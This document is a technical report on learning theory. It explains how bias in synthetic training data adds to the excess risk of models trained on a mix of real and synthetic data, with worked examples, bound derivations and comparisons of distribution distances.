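# How bias in synthetic training data affects the excess risk of a model trained on real and synthetic data

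## Excess risk and the two sources of training data

Synthetic training data are examples produced by a computer program rather than collected from the world. People use them when real data are scarce, private or expensive to label. Medical imaging is a typical case. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (Kua and Song, 2026) trains classifiers on a skin-image dataset with 6,306 training images, only 72 of them in the rarest class. A generator, which is any procedure that produces more examples, can enlarge such a set without anyone collecting more images. But generated images follow a somewhat different distribution from real ones, and a model trained on both learns some of that difference. The standard measure of the harm is excess risk, the amount by which a trained model's expected error on real data exceeds the lowest that any model of its kind could reach.

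### Risk and excess risk

A loss function assigns a number to each prediction, given the true answer. In classification the usual choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The population risk of a model f is its expected loss on a fresh example. This risk depends on the distribution the example is drawn from, so R_P(f) denotes the risk on real data, which follow the distribution P. Nobody knows P, so R_P(f) can't be computed, and training relies on the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the training examples. Empirical risk minimization, the most common way to train a model, picks the model with the lowest empirical risk from some class of candidates.

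Suppose a spam filter's only input is the number of links in an email. Four kinds of email are equally common under P, and a sample of 20 emails happens to include five of each.

| Links in the email | Probability of spam under P | Spam among the five collected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0 |
| One | 0.4 | 3 |
| Two | 0.9 | 5 |
| Three or more | 0.4 | 2 |

The model class consists of five threshold rules: flag every email, flag those with at least one, two or three links, or flag none. "At least two" is the best rule, with a population risk of (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.6)/4 = 0.30. "At least one" is second best, at 0.35. But on the 20 emails, "at least one" makes five mistakes and "at least two" makes six, so empirical risk minimization picks "at least one". That rule has an empirical risk of 0.25 and an excess risk of 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05.

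That 0.05 is sampling error. Three of the five one-link emails were spam, although the long-run share is two in five, and a large enough sample would almost certainly have corrected this. The best possible filter, called the Bayes classifier, flags only emails with exactly two links (those with many links may be newsletters) and has a risk of 0.25. No threshold rule can flag only those emails. The 0.05 gap in risk between the best threshold rule and the Bayes classifier is the approximation error. Only a richer model class, not more data, can reduce it. However, a richer class also contains more candidates, so there is more chance that a bad one fits the sample by luck.

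Definitions of excess risk differ in their baseline. *Learning theory from first principles* (Bach, 2020) measures it from the Bayes risk, which includes the approximation error. Kua and Song measure it from the risk of the best model in the class, which leaves the approximation error out, and this report does the same. The two baselines coincide in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2024), which measures from the Bayes error but assumes that a model with unlimited real data would reach it.

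### Training on both sources

Now add the second source. There are n real examples, which are independent draws from P, and m synthetic examples, which are draws from the generator's distribution G. A model trains on all n + m of them. Its eventual work is with real emails or real patients, so R_P is what counts, and the model's risk on synthetic data, R_G, is of interest only for what it reveals about R_P. The training objective is

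(1 − w) × (average loss on the n real examples) + w × (average loss on the m synthetic examples),

where w, the synthetic weight, lies between 0 and 1. Plain pooling throws all the examples together and counts each one equally, which amounts to setting w = m/(n + m). With 20 real emails and 180 synthetic ones, plain pooling makes w equal to 0.9. Someone who trusts the real emails more could keep all 180 synthetic ones and set w to 0.2, and each real email would then count 36 times as much as each synthetic one.

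The spam filter shows why the weight matters. Suppose the generator matches P except that 70% of its one-link emails are spam, against 40% under P. The rules "at least one" and "at least two" disagree only about one-link emails. In a mixture with synthetic weight w, a share 0.4 + 0.3w of those emails is spam, which exceeds one half once w exceeds 1/3. Above that weight, the wrong rule has the lower objective even with unlimited data of both kinds, so the excess risk of 0.05 is permanent. Below it, the same generator does no lasting harm, because the right rule still has the lower objective. Plain pooling exceeds a weight of 1/3 at the eleventh synthetic email. Jain and colleagues describe a related problem with pooling. In a simple problem of estimating a mean, adding ever more synthetic data to a fixed real sample leaves the estimate only as good as one from synthetic data alone.

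The meaning of the letter α varies across the original papers. Jain and colleagues use it for the synthetic weight, w. Kua and Song use it for the number of synthetic images per real image, so w = α/(1 + α). In the older literature on learning across domains, it is often the weight on the real data, 1 − w.

It also matters whether the generator was trained on the real sample. A fixed generator is independent of that sample. It may be a simulator, or an image model that someone else trained on other data. Jain and colleagues extend the idea to any cheaper source of data, which they call "surrogate" data, provided its examples are independent of the real ones. Film reviews from a different website are one example. A fitted generator is trained on the same n examples as the classifier. Kua and Song study only this case, which is the natural one when privacy or licensing rules out other data.

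Fitting the generator to the same sample complicates the theory, because standard guarantees require training examples to be drawn independently from the distribution on which the model will work. Zheng, Wu and Li (2023) point out in *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation* that fitted generators break both parts of this requirement: G generally differs from P, and G depends on the real sample. Replacing one real example may change the generator and, with it, every synthetic example. A generator that had learned the spam shares from the 20 emails above would make 60% of its one-link emails spam, and a million emails from it would only repeat the original sampling error. However, a fitted generator's bias may shrink as n grows, while a fixed generator's bias does not.

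### Rates, probabilities and stability

Guarantees on excess risk are upper bounds that depend on n, m and some measure of how far G is from P. Much of the discussion concerns their rates, which describe how quickly an error shrinks as the data grows. A rate leaves out constant factors (the symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant"), so it does not determine how large the error is at any given n. For a single rule chosen in advance, the empirical risk is an average of n independent losses and typically differs from the population risk by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so four times the data halves the error. Some easier problems, such as those where a model in the class makes no mistakes, allow the much faster rate of 1/n.

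A trained model's excess risk is random because its training sample is random. One kind of bound limits the average excess risk over all possible samples. A high-probability bound instead gives a number that the excess risk stays below with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small fixed value such as 0.05. This probability is over the draw of the training data, so when δ is 0.05, the excess risk may still exceed the bound for up to one sample in twenty.

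With real data alone, the empirical risks of all K rules are within √(ln(2K/δ)/(2n)) of their population risks, with probability at least 1 − δ. The excess risk of the rule with the lowest empirical risk is then at most twice that amount, because the empirical risk may be too low for the chosen rule and too high for the best one. For the five spam rules, with δ = 0.05 and n = 20, the bound is 0.73. This is correct but not useful, since even the worst rule's risk is only 0.25 above the best rule's. With n = 2,000, the bound is 0.073, which is small enough to be useful. Bach calls a bound "vacuous" when it is too large to exclude anything, such as a bound above 1 on a loss that never exceeds 1. Bounds for deep networks are often vacuous, so Kua and Song use theirs to explain trends in accuracy and not to guarantee specific values.

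Counting the rules works when there are five of them, but not for a neural network, whose parameters can take infinitely many values. Uniform stability is a property of the training algorithm, so it doesn't require a count. An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant β if replacing any one training example changes the trained model's loss on any example by at most β. For instance, a model that always predicts the average of n training labels between 0 and 1 has β = 1/n under the absolute loss, because replacing one label moves the average by at most 1/n. Algorithms that solve convex problems with a fixed penalty on large parameters also tend to have a β of order 1/n.

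Zheng and colleagues cite a nearly optimal bound for a learning algorithm with stability β. If the algorithm is trained on n independent examples from one distribution and the loss is at most M, then with high probability the gap between empirical and population risk is at most of the order of β log n + M/√n, ignoring factors that depend on δ. When β is 1/n, the second term dominates and the bound shrinks at the usual 1/√n rate. Under the 0-1 loss, however, changing one training example can flip a prediction. In general, as Kua and Song note, only β ≤ 1 is then guaranteed, and the stability terms become too large to interpret as numbers.

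### Where the question came from

Statisticians studied a version of this problem, called covariate shift, long before modern generative models. Under covariate shift, the inputs follow different distributions in training and in use, but the relation between input and label stays the same. Shimodaira showed in 2000 that reweighting the training examples by the ratio of the two input densities is asymptotically optimal when the model is misspecified. Machine learning researchers studied a broader version called domain adaptation. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) examined when a classifier trained on one "source" domain can work on a different "target" domain. *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues, 2007) added a small labelled sample from the target and bounded the risk of a model that minimizes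 a weighted combination of the two empirical risks.

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the fullest account of that work. Its opening example is a spam filter trained on mail from many existing users and then adapted to a new user who has marked only a few messages. If generated mail replaces the existing users' mail, this is the setting described above, including the weight. The paper's main bound for the two combined sources compares the trained model with the best in its class on the target domain, so it is a bound on excess risk.

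Unlike source domains, generators can supply as many training examples as needed, and people often fit them to the target sample itself. *G2R Bound* (2019), an early paper on this setting, studies classifiers trained on the output of generative adversarial networks, which are generators trained against a second network that separates real examples from generated ones. It reports that the older domain-adaptation bound overestimates the error in this case.

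Experiments gave mixed results. Training on samples from adversarial generators lowered accuracy on standard image benchmarks in some studies and improved a liver-lesion classifier in another. Later successes with text-to-image models were hard to interpret because those models had learned from huge external datasets, and real images retrieved from the same datasets worked as well or better. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that generated images could help a classifier on the CIFAR-10 image benchmark if it was trained without standard augmentation such as flipping, but could hurt if such augmentation was already in use. They also gave what they believed to be the first learning guarantee for generative data augmentation, which means training on real examples together with samples from a generator fitted to them. The guarantee bounds the gap between the model's training error and its risk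 on real data; bounding the excess risk takes a further step.

Several groups have since extended the theory. Jain and colleagues treated the synthetic weight as tunable and studied how test error depends jointly on n, m and w when the surrogate data are independent of the real sample. Shidani and colleagues (2026) used stability to find the best ratio of synthetic to real data. Abeykoon, Muia and Goldstein (2026), in *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation*, derived a high-probability bound on excess risk for mixtures of real and synthetic data. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, studied training on synthetic data alone. They measured error relative to the Bayes classifier and focused on the problems that can arise when the generator misses part of the real distribution. Kua and Song extended the 2023 bound of Zheng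 and colleagues to the excess risk of a classifier whose generator was trained only on the classifier's own training set.

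## Splitting the error into sampling error and distribution bias

A model trained on real and synthetic data has excess risk because its sample is finite and because its training objective describes a mixture of the real distribution P and the synthetic distribution G instead of P alone. A short argument bounds each of these two contributions separately. The bounds hold for any loss and any model class, but they are loose for many of them because they are so general. Comparing the bounds with the exact answer to a simple problem shows how loose they can be.

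### The general bound

For a model f, the mixture risk is

R_w(f) = (1 − w)R_P(f) + wR_G(f).

This is the expected value of the weighted training objective. The objective computed on the n real and m synthetic examples is the empirical risk R̂_w(f). Let f̂ be the trained model, which has the lowest empirical risk in the class, and let f₀ be the model in the class with the lowest real risk, R_P. The bound also uses D, the largest gap in either direction between R_P(f) and R_G(f) over all models in the class, and U, the largest gap between R̂_w(f) and R_w(f) over the same class.

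The excess risk is R_P(f̂) − R_P(f₀). The proof adds and subtracts the mixture risk and the empirical risk of each model, which splits the excess risk exactly into a sum of five differences.

| Difference | Upper limit | What the limit requires |
|---|---|---|
| R_P(f̂) − R_w(f̂) | wD | D is finite |
| R_w(f̂) − R̂_w(f̂) | U | Nothing, but computing a value for U requires independent examples |
| R̂_w(f̂) − R̂_w(f₀) | 0 | f̂ minimizes the empirical risk |
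| R̂_w(f₀) − R_w(f₀) | U | Nothing, with the same proviso about U |
| R_w(f₀) − R_P(f₀) | wD | D is finite |

Adding the limits gives

excess risk ≤ 2wD + 2U.

The term 2wD is the distribution bias and 2U is the sampling error.

The limit wD follows from the identity R_P(f) − R_w(f) = w(R_P(f) − R_G(f)), which holds for every f because the real data's share of the mixture, 1 − w, cancels when one subtracts the mixture risk from the real risk. The factor of 2 appears because the proof switches between the real and mixture risks twice, once for the trained model and once for the best one. In the worst case, the trained model's risk is D lower on synthetic data than on real data, and the best model's risk is D higher.

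The factor of 2 on U also appears with real data alone, because U is counted once for f̂ and once for f₀. The trained model f̂ depends on the sample, so its bound has to cover every model that training might have picked. The deviation for the best model f₀ is usually much smaller than U, because f₀ doesn't depend on the sample. Using U for both simplifies the bound and at most doubles the sampling error term.

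The zero in the middle row assumes that training finds the true minimum of the objective. If training stops at a model whose empirical risk is within ε of the minimum, the bound grows by ε. It is easy to make ε small for convex problems, but for deep networks nobody can usually verify how large it is, so the bound describes idealized training.

### Versions of the same split

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, proved a version of this bound for any number of data sources. They were motivated by crowdsourced data and data from several laboratories, where some sources may be unreliable. In their theorem, each source adds twice its weight times its largest risk gap to the bound. The real sample is a source with a gap of zero, so with one generator the sum of these terms is 2wD.

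They also give a limit on U, for a loss between 0 and M. Changing one real example moves the weighted objective by at most (1 − w)M/n, and changing one synthetic example moves it by at most wM/m. When all the examples are independent and each has so little influence, a standard result called McDiarmid's inequality keeps U close to its average. The average itself depends on the richness of the model class. Konstantinov and Lampert measure richness with the Rademacher complexity, which is how closely the losses of some model in the class can track a random pattern of plus and minus signs. With probability at least 95%, U is then at most

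2 × (weighted average of the two Rademacher complexities) + 4.4M × √((1 − w)²/n + w²/m).

Both terms double in the excess risk bound. For linear classifiers with bounded weights and inputs, the complexity shrinks as 1/√n for n real examples and as 1/√m for m synthetic ones.

*Beyond Real Data* (Shidani, Farghly and colleagues, 2026) derives a related bound with only one wD. It starts from the same identity but compares the trained model's real risk with that model's training error, so it switches from real to mixture risk only once and doesn't need f₀. This bound helps predict how a trained model will perform, but bounding the excess risk also requires comparing the training error with the best achievable risk, which adds the second wD.

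Shidani and colleagues also bound the sampling error of each source separately, then average the two bounds with weights 1 − w and w. The resulting bound is loose. With equal numbers of real and synthetic examples, plain pooling gives the same bound as real data alone, although twice the data should reduce it by a factor of √2. But the separate bounds hold for every w at once, so one can choose w after looking at the data, whereas Konstantinov and Lampert's combined bound holds for a weight fixed in advance.

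When w is 1, the model is trained on synthetic data alone. This is common when privacy rules prevent a hospital from sharing its records, the case that motivates *PRISM* (Asiaee, Yan and colleagues, 2026). *PRISM* bounds the gap between R_P and R_G by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This bound holds for any loss between 0 and 1. It is used once for the trained model and once for the best model, so the excess risk bound contains twice the total variation distance. If a predictor uses only some of the columns in the records, the distance has to cover only those columns and the outcome.

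The split changes slightly when the real sample itself has the wrong composition. *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (2026) studies data with a rare class, where the model should do well on a balanced population and all the synthetic examples belong to the rare class. Its bound has one part for the sampling error that balanced real data would also have, one for the difference between real and synthetic examples of the rare class, and one for any remaining imbalance. With 900 common and 100 rare examples, adding 800 synthetic examples makes the imbalance term zero. With any other number, the mixture would have the wrong class proportions, which would cause bias even if the generator were perfect.

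### The two terms in the spam filter

In the spam filter example from the previous section, the generator raises the share of spam among one-link emails from 40% to 70% and is otherwise correct. One-link emails are a quarter of all mail, so this change lowers the risk of rules that flag them by 0.3/4 = 0.075 and raises the risk of rules that don't by the same amount. D is therefore 0.075.

The limit on sampling error for K rules also applies to weighted data if (1 − w)²/n + w²/m replaces 1/n. The inverse of that expression acts as an effective sample size. With 20 real and 180 synthetic emails, plain pooling gives the largest effective sample size, 200, which is the full number of examples. At w = 0.2 it is only 31, because the 20 real emails get most of the weight. The table gives the resulting limits at 95% confidence.

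| Synthetic weight | Bias term, 2wD | Limit on 2U, 20 real and 180 synthetic emails | Limit on 2U, 2,000 real and 18,000 synthetic emails | Actual excess risk with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (real data only) | 0 | 0.73 | 0.073 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.030 | 0.58 | 0.058 | 0 |
| 0.9 (plain pooling) | 0.135 | 0.23 | 0.023 | 0.05 |

A hundred times as much data divides the sampling term by ten and leaves the bias term unchanged. For the small sample, the total bound is lowest under plain pooling, at 0.37. For the large sample, it is lowest with real data only, at 0.073, compared with 0.158 under plain pooling. However, the small-sample bounds are all vacuous because they exceed 0.25, the excess risk of the worst rule.

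The bias term is more informative here. With unlimited real and synthetic data, U is zero and the trained rule's excess risk is at most 2wD = 0.15w. The second-best rule has an excess risk of 0.05, so training must pick the best rule when 0.15w is below 0.05, or equivalently when w is below 1/3. The filter switches to the wrong rule at exactly w = 1/3. Just above that weight, the excess risk is 0.05 and the bound is barely higher, so a factor smaller than 2 on wD would require further assumptions about the problem.

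At other weights the bound is loose. Below 1/3 the actual bias is zero, and at w = 1 the bound is three times the actual excess risk. Some of this looseness comes from limiting the two risk gaps separately. Before that step, the bias is

w × [(R_P(f̂) − R_G(f̂)) − (R_P(f₀) − R_G(f₀))],

which depends only on how the gap differs between the two models. A gap that is the same for every model cancels. Suppose, for instance, that synthetic labels in a regression problem contain extra random noise with mean zero, independent of the inputs. Under squared loss, the noise adds its variance to R_G for every model. D may then be large, but the noise doesn't favour one model over another and causes no bias, although it does increase the sampling error.

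### An exact case: estimating a mean

The mean-estimation problem of Jain and colleagues has a simple exact formula for the total error. The task is to estimate the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian distribution whose coordinates are independent with variance 1. The synthetic examples are independent of the real ones and have the same variances, but their mean lies at a distance δ from the real mean. (Here δ is a distance, not a failure probability.) The loss is the squared distance between the estimate and an example, so the excess risk is the squared distance between the estimate and the real mean.

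Under plain pooling the estimate is the average of all n + m examples, which equals 1 − w times the real average plus w times the synthetic average. Its expected value lies at a distance wδ from the real mean, in the direction of the synthetic mean. This contributes w²δ² to the squared distance. The estimate also fluctuates around its expected value. The average of n + m independent examples has variance 1/(n + m) in each coordinate, and there are d coordinates. Averaged over possible samples, the excess risk is therefore

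w²δ² + d/(n + m).

If d = 10, n = 100, δ² = 0.2 and the offset is spread evenly over the ten coordinates, the synthetic mean is off by 0.14 in each. The average of the 100 real examples has a typical error of 0.10 per coordinate, so the synthetic mean is somewhat less accurate.

| Synthetic examples, m | Weight, w | Bias, w²δ² | Sampling error, d/(n + m) | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
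| 50 | 0.33 | 0.022 | 0.067 | 0.089 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.165 | 0.009 | 0.174 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |

Adding 50 synthetic examples reduces the error by 11%, even though the generator is less accurate than the average of the real data. With 100, the error is the same as with real data alone. Adding more raises the error toward the bias floor, δ² = 0.2, which is twice the error from real data alone.

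Since n/(n + m) equals 1 − w, the sampling error is (d/n)(1 − w). Synthetic data therefore reduce the sampling error by (d/n)w but add w²δ² in distribution bias. Pooling helps as long as w is below the break-even point, (d/n)/δ², which is 0.5 here. If δ² were smaller than d/n, pooling any number of synthetic examples would help.

These results are for plain pooling. A weight chosen separately from m can do better, and a later section works out the best one for this example. The calculation also requires the errors of the real and synthetic averages to be independent, but fitting the generator to the same 100 examples would correlate them. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Functional Data* (Qi, Dai and Zhu, 2026) handles this by conditioning on the real sample and bounding the two parts separately.

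### Linear and quadratic bias

The bias term in the general bound, 2wD, is proportional to w, but the exact bias in the Gaussian example is proportional to w². If the estimate can be any point in space, D is infinite, because the gap between R_P and R_G keeps growing as the estimate moves away from both means. If the class contains only estimates within δ of the real mean, which is just wide enough to include the synthetic mean, then D = 3δ² = 0.6. At w = 1/3, the bias term is then 0.4, which is 18 times the exact bias of 0.022.

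The general bound allows the trained model to be anywhere in the class, including where the risk gap is largest. In the Gaussian example, a small synthetic weight moves the estimate only slightly, to a distance wδ from the real mean when data of both kinds are unlimited. This shift changes the gap between R_P and R_G by 2wδ², and multiplying by the synthetic weight w gives 2w²δ². The general bound also replaces the middle difference, R̂_w(f̂) − R̂_w(f₀), with zero. In this example it is −w²δ², because the estimate has a lower mixture risk than the real mean. The sum is w²δ², where one factor of w comes from the share of synthetic data in the objective and the other from the distance the estimate moves.

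This argument depends on the shape of the risk near its minimum. R_P is flat at the real mean and rises with the square of the distance from it, so a small displacement adds very little risk. Random fluctuations displace the estimate by an amount of order 1/√(n + m), so the sampling error is of order 1/(n + m). The spam filter's risk has no such shape because there are only five rules to choose from, so its bias appears in a single jump. In an intermediate case, where R_P rose with the fourth power of the distance and G still pulled the estimate steadily in one direction, the bias would be of order w^(4/3), which is closer to linear.

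The distinction affects how much synthetic data to use. Shidani and colleagues show that, under plain pooling, a bound with linear bias is lowest with either no synthetic data or unlimited synthetic data. Let s = √(n/(n + m)), which falls from 1 to 0 as m grows. If A is the sampling term for real data alone, the sampling term with pooling is A·s. The weight w equals 1 − s², so the bias is D(1 − s²). (Both terms are doubled in the excess risk bound, which doesn't affect the comparison.) Their sum is concave in s, so its minimum is at one end of the range. It is therefore best to use no synthetic data if D exceeds A, and as much as possible otherwise.

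That advice would be wrong for the Gaussian example, where 50 synthetic examples give a lower error than either extreme. Even if the sampling error shrank faster, in proportion to 1/(n + m), the total would be linear in w and its minimum would again be at an end. Quadratic bias moves the minimum away from the end because the first few synthetic examples reduce the sampling error by an amount proportional to w but add bias proportional only to w². In experiments on CIFAR-10 and on brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis, Shidani and colleagues found that test error fell and then rose as the share of synthetic data increased. They call the traditional bound loose for this reason and develop a different analysis.

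### Smooth losses in general

The quadratic form extends to other models whose risk is a smooth function of their parameters. Let θ be the vector of parameters and θ₀ the real optimum, where R_P is lowest. Let θ_w be the optimum of the mixture risk, where training would end with unlimited data. The vector g is the gradient of R_G at θ₀, meaning its slope in each parameter. The matrix H of second derivatives of R_P at θ₀ describes how sharply the real risk curves upward.

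The gradient of R_P is zero at θ₀, because θ₀ is its minimum. The gradient of the mixture risk at θ₀ is therefore just wg. Moving from θ₀ by a small step v changes this gradient by about Hv when w is small, since the mixture then has nearly the same curvature as R_P. At the mixture optimum the gradient must be zero, so wg + Hv ≈ 0, and

θ_w ≈ θ₀ − wH⁻¹g.

Near its minimum, R_P exceeds its lowest value by about ½vᵀHv. Substituting the step gives the bias:

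R_P(θ_w) − R_P(θ₀) ≈ ½w²gᵀH⁻¹g.

In the Gaussian example, H is twice the identity matrix and g has length 2δ, so the formula gives w²δ², the correct value. Jain and colleagues derive the same expansion, but their published formula omits the factor of ½. It would give 2w²δ² here, which contradicts their own exact result.

They also include the sampling error. Let K and K_G be the covariance matrices of the loss gradient at θ₀ for a single real and a single synthetic example. With the factor of ½ restored, the expected excess risk is approximately

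½[w²gᵀH⁻¹g + ((1 − w)²/n)·tr(H⁻¹K) + (w²/m)·tr(H⁻¹K_G)],

where tr denotes the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Noisy synthetic labels increase K_G, and their effect vanishes as m grows. The term with g does not depend on n or m except through w.

To leading order, the bias depends on G only through g. If R_G has zero slope at θ₀, the mixture optimum hardly moves, even if the synthetic risk is much higher than the real risk or curves differently. If R_G does slope there, the optimum moves because leaving θ₀ can lower the synthetic risk. The inverse of H magnifies slopes in directions where R_P is nearly flat, since moving in those directions raises the real risk only slightly. Jain and colleagues point out that two distributions may be far apart in total variation and still have a small g, in which case the synthetic data are useful.

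In linear regression with squared loss, each entry of g is −2 times the average, over synthetic examples, of one input feature multiplied by the best real model's error. If the true relation is linear with no intercept, the model class consists of such relations, and the generator reproduces the true relation correctly, then the errors average to zero at every input. In that case g is zero regardless of which inputs the generator produces most often.

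But if the model class is too simple, a generator can cause bias even when all its labels are correct. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1 and let the label be exactly x², while the model can only fit a line y = θx. The best slope for real data is 0.75. Suppose the generator labels every example correctly but only produces values of x between 0 and 0.5, where the curve is lower and the best slope is 0.375. Then g is 0.0625 and H is 2/3. At w = 0.2, the formula predicts that the slope will fall by 0.019, and the exact fall is 0.022.

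The same example shows where the expansion becomes inaccurate. At w = 1 the formula predicts a fall of 0.094 in the slope, but the actual fall is 0.375. The gap arises because the mixture's curvature is close to that of R_P only when w is small. At w = 1 it equals that of R_G, which is four times lower because the synthetic inputs are smaller. Jain and colleagues state the result for weights up to a maximum that is at most 1, and they require w times the length of g to be small, which holds if the generator is good or its data have little weight. If g is small and the two risks have nearly the same curvature, the formula is valid for all weights. Plain pooling with many more synthetic than real examples puts w close to 1, where the formula can easily be invalid if the generator is biased.

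The proof also requires the real and synthetic examples to be independent. R_P must have a single minimum, with upward curvature in every direction, and the number of parameters must stay fixed while n and m grow. Large neural networks don't meet these conditions, because they have many parameters and many settings of those parameters are equally good.

The quadratic form nevertheless seems to describe some networks reasonably well. Jain and colleagues propose an empirical formula for test error in which the bias is w² times the excess error of a model trained on unlimited surrogate data alone. In one test, they trained an image classifier on a mix of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. CIFAR-100 has entirely different categories, and a separate network had assigned CIFAR-10 labels to its images. They estimated the excess error from unlimited surrogate data alone at 0.199, so the formula predicts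 a bias of 0.05 at w = 0.5, whereas a bias proportional to w would be 0.10. The formula matched the measured errors well across different mixtures, although the theory behind it does not cover classification error.

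## Choosing how to measure the difference between the distributions

The general bound accounts for the generator's bias through D, the largest gap between real and synthetic risk over the model class. Nobody can compute D exactly, because it depends on the unknown distribution P and on every model in the class. Published guarantees usually replace D with a larger, simpler quantity, such as the total variation or Wasserstein distance between P and G. Each replacement requires a different assumption about the loss or the models, and a poor choice can make the bound vacuous even when the difference between P and G is harmless.

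Many of these measures are integral probability metrics. An integral probability metric is the largest difference between a function's average under P and its average under G, across a chosen set of functions of an example. Shidani and colleagues write D this way, with the models' losses as the functions. Adding functions to the set cannot lower the metric, so any set that contains every model's loss gives an upper limit on D. Total variation uses all functions with values between 0 and 1, and Wasserstein-1 uses all functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) places both in this family, along with the maximum mean discrepancy, whose functions come from a chosen measure of similarity between examples.

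### Total variation distance

The previous section defined the total variation distance (TV) by the event whose probability differs most between P and G. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, give an equivalent definition that makes the risk bound easy to prove. Draw a real and a synthetic example together, in whatever joint way makes them identical as often as possible. TV is the probability that they still differ. Identical examples have the same loss, and if the loss lies between 0 and M, different examples have losses at most M apart. Therefore

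|R_P(f) − R_G(f)| ≤ M·TV for every model f,

and the bias term in the general bound is at most 2wM·TV. Kua and Song use this inequality in their excess risk bound.

The inequality needs no assumption about the model, and it can be exact. For example, the spam generator that raises the spam share among one-link emails from 40% to 70% changes the label on 7.5% of all mail, so TV is 0.075, the same as D. But the inequality requires the loss to have an upper limit. Squared loss on unbounded data has none, so TV gives no bound in the Gaussian example of the previous section, even though it is only 0.18 there.

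TV also counts events that no practical model responds to. If a generator's images all lack the faint sensor noise of real photographs, TV may be close to 1 even though a classifier would treat both kinds alike. (Some authors define the distance as twice this amount, so a published value may run from 0 to 2.)

### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein-1 distance (W₁) is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Pair real and synthetic examples so that the average distance within a pair is W₁. If a model's loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the losses within a pair differ by at most L·W₁ on average, and so

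|R_P(f) − R_G(f)| ≤ L·W₁.

A function with such a limit on its rate of change is Lipschitz with constant L. Here the loss composed with the model must be Lipschitz as a function of the whole example. For logistic regression with a weight vector of Euclidean norm 3, the loss changes by at most 3 per unit of distance between inputs, so L is 3. The 0-1 loss has no finite L when inputs are continuous, because an arbitrarily small step across the decision boundary flips the prediction. Deep networks may have a finite L that is too large to be useful.

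W₁ also depends on the units of the features. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies distances along that feature by 100 and makes the loss change 100 times less per unit, so a value of W₁ means little without L.

### Where the two distances disagree

Suppose the real data are spread evenly over the points 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on, and the generator shifts every point by 0.01. The two grids never overlap, so TV is 1, its maximum, but W₁ is only 0.01. If a different generator copies the real distribution but moves 1% of the mass by 500 units, TV is 0.01 and W₁ is 5.

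For a loss that lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most 1 per unit, both inequalities apply, and the smaller bound is 0.01 in each case. The other distance gives a vacuous bound. If only one assumption holds, the smaller distance may not bound the risk gap. A model that memorized the shifted grid could be right on every synthetic point and wrong on every real one, a risk gap of 1, because nothing limits how fast its loss changes. Someone who used the second generator to estimate a mean would be off by 5 units, despite a TV of 0.01.

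Gibbs and Su collect inequalities that relate such distances. Any mass that moves travels at least the smallest distance between two distinct points and at most the diameter of the space, so W₁ lies between TV times the first length and TV times the second. The two examples are at opposite ends of this range. An unbounded space has no finite diameter, so TV can converge to zero even when W₁ does not. In an example that Gibbs and Su take from Dudley, a fraction 1/n of the mass moves n units, so TV shrinks to zero as n grows while W₁ stays at 1.

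W₁ often seems the natural choice for high-dimensional data such as images because it is small when two distributions lie close together, even if they don't overlap. However, Odunlami and colleagues prove that without a Lipschitz condition, even an arbitrarily small W₁ guarantees nothing where G lacks coverage. The next section discusses this problem.

### Divergences restricted to the model class

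Ben-David and colleagues objected that TV can't be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and that it includes events unrelated to the errors of the models under consideration. Their alternative uses only the regions where two models in the class disagree. Let Δ be the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between the probability that the two disagree under P and under G. (Their "HΔH-divergence" is 2Δ.) Δ never exceeds TV, and estimating it requires no labels.

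Unlabelled data can't show whether the two distributions call for the same predictions, so the bound needs a second quantity. Let h be the model with the lowest sum of real and synthetic risk, and let λ be that sum. Under the 0-1 loss, a model f can only be wrong on a real example if h is wrong or f disagrees with h. This gives the chain

R_P(f) ≤ R_P(h) + P(f ≠ h)
≤ R_P(h) + G(f ≠ h) + Δ
≤ R_P(h) + R_G(h) + R_G(f) + Δ
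= R_G(f) + Δ + λ.

The argument also works with P and G exchanged, so D ≤ Δ + λ.

The main theorem applies this to weighted training. Let V be the VC dimension of the class, meaning the largest number of points that its models can label in every possible way, and let Δ̂ be the estimate of Δ from u unlabelled examples of each kind. If f̂ minimizes the weighted empirical risk, then with probability at least 1 − δ its excess risk is at most

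4√((1 − w)²/n + w²/m) × √(2V log(2(n + m + 1)) + 2 log(8/δ))
+ 2w[Δ̂ + 4√((2V log(2u) + log(8/δ))/u) + λ].

The first line is the sampling error, with the same effective sample size as in the general bound. The second line is the distribution bias, including an allowance for the error in estimating Δ. The weight must be fixed before anyone looks at the labels.

The λ term limits the bound's usefulness. If the generator is perfect, Δ is zero but λ is twice the lowest risk of any model in the class. For the spam filter, λ is then 0.60, so the theorem gives a bias term of 1.2w even though the generator has no bias. The bound therefore suits problems in which some model is nearly always right on both distributions, and it is a poor fit for noisy labels. Estimating λ also requires labelled real data, which is scarce. Many other bounds are also hard to evaluate. About two thirds of those tabulated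 in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) contain a term that can't be estimated.

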